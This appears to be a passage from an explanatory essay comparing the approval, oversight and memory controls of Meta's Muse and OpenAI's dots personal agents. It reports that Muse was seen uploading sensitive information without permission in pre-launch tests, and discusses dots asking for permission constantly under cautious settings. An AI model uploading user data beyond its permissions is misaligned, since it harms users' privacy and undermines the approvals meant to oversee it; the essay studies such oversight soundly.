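| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The user approves every one | The user approves every one |
| Other actions | Muse asks before steps such as sending an email. For tasks other than purchases, users can give permission in advance and choose how long it lasts | Built-in rules decide when to ask. Users can add rules that allow an action, require approval or block it |
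| Checking the work | A record of past and planned actions. Users can watch Muse browse and take over | A view of current tasks and recent results. Users can delete tasks |

The Muse column is based on Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), and the rules for dots come from two launch reports, Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it can read from the connected apps but can't send messages or change anything.

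Requiring approval for every purchase is a practical answer to fully updated deference. Even if Muse were certain that the woman wanted the cottage, it would have to show her the booking and wait for her approval. A second agent checks Muse's actions against the permissions she has given, which protects her if Muse exceeds them. But the second agent can't tell whether she still wants something she has permitted.

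The agent also asks for her approval only after it has decided to search by the sea and which places to leave out, perhaps because of a remark she made in the spring. She can refuse to book the cottage, but the screen may show nothing to remind her of the mountains. An open question before the search would help an undecided person more.

If an assistant asks too often, the user may stop reading its requests. Suppose she reads only half of them and approves the rest. When there is a 90% chance that she wants the cottage, asking is then worth 8 instead of 9, while booking without asking is worth 7. Her inattention halves the gain from asking, and if the interruption bothers her enough to subtract 1, no gain is left. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos said the company had been criticized because the cautious early settings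 made dots ask for permission constantly. OpenAI has since made dots less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. This avoids needless interruptions when she still agrees, but it also gives her fewer chances to say that she has changed her mind.

The rules work only if the agent follows them. Thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, asked for confirmation in 94% of the general cases where it should have and almost 100% of the financial ones. Dots launched with a newer model, so its figures may differ. Gulf News' *Meta's new AI can read your emails* describes a Reuters report that Meta employees saw Muse upload sensitive information without permission in tests before the launch. Meta says it delayed the launch to improve security and that nobody can guarantee the agent will never make a mistake.

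### Correcting what the agent remembers

Meta advertises that Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once. This can be useful, for example when it remembers a guest's allergy before a dinner party. But relying on a single mention also led the models that Zhang and colleagues tested to record that people were learning French. A single mention is probably a better guide to a lasting fact, such as an allergy, than to a wish, which may pass within a week.

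Meta lets users see and edit what Muse remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or delete everything. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes similar ways to review, change and remove ChatGPT's memories, which can come from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users could use these controls to correct many of the errors that annotators found, and a user can tell better than any annotator whether she is learning French.

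She has to look, though, and she may not know what to look for. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that people were often surprised by the profiles advertising systems had built of them, and that people find it hard to anticipate what a language model can infer from their writing. An agent could help by mentioning an inference when it is about to use it. For example, saying "I'm looking by the sea because you mentioned it in March" lets her correct the assumption.

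An agent can sometimes find out what its user wants by making a suggestion. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots, has one that has learned which playgrounds suit his two-year-old son and suggests a family outing each Sunday. The profile will be out of date once the boy outgrows those playgrounds, but the family can turn down an unwanted suggestion in a moment. If the agent treats their refusals as new information, it can also learn that something has changed.

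A purchase made on the same outdated profile would cost more. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet*. Approving coffee beans in advance would save the woman a weekly question at little risk. Before approving a non-refundable cottage, she would have to be sure she wouldn't change her mind, because the agent would no longer have to check with her.
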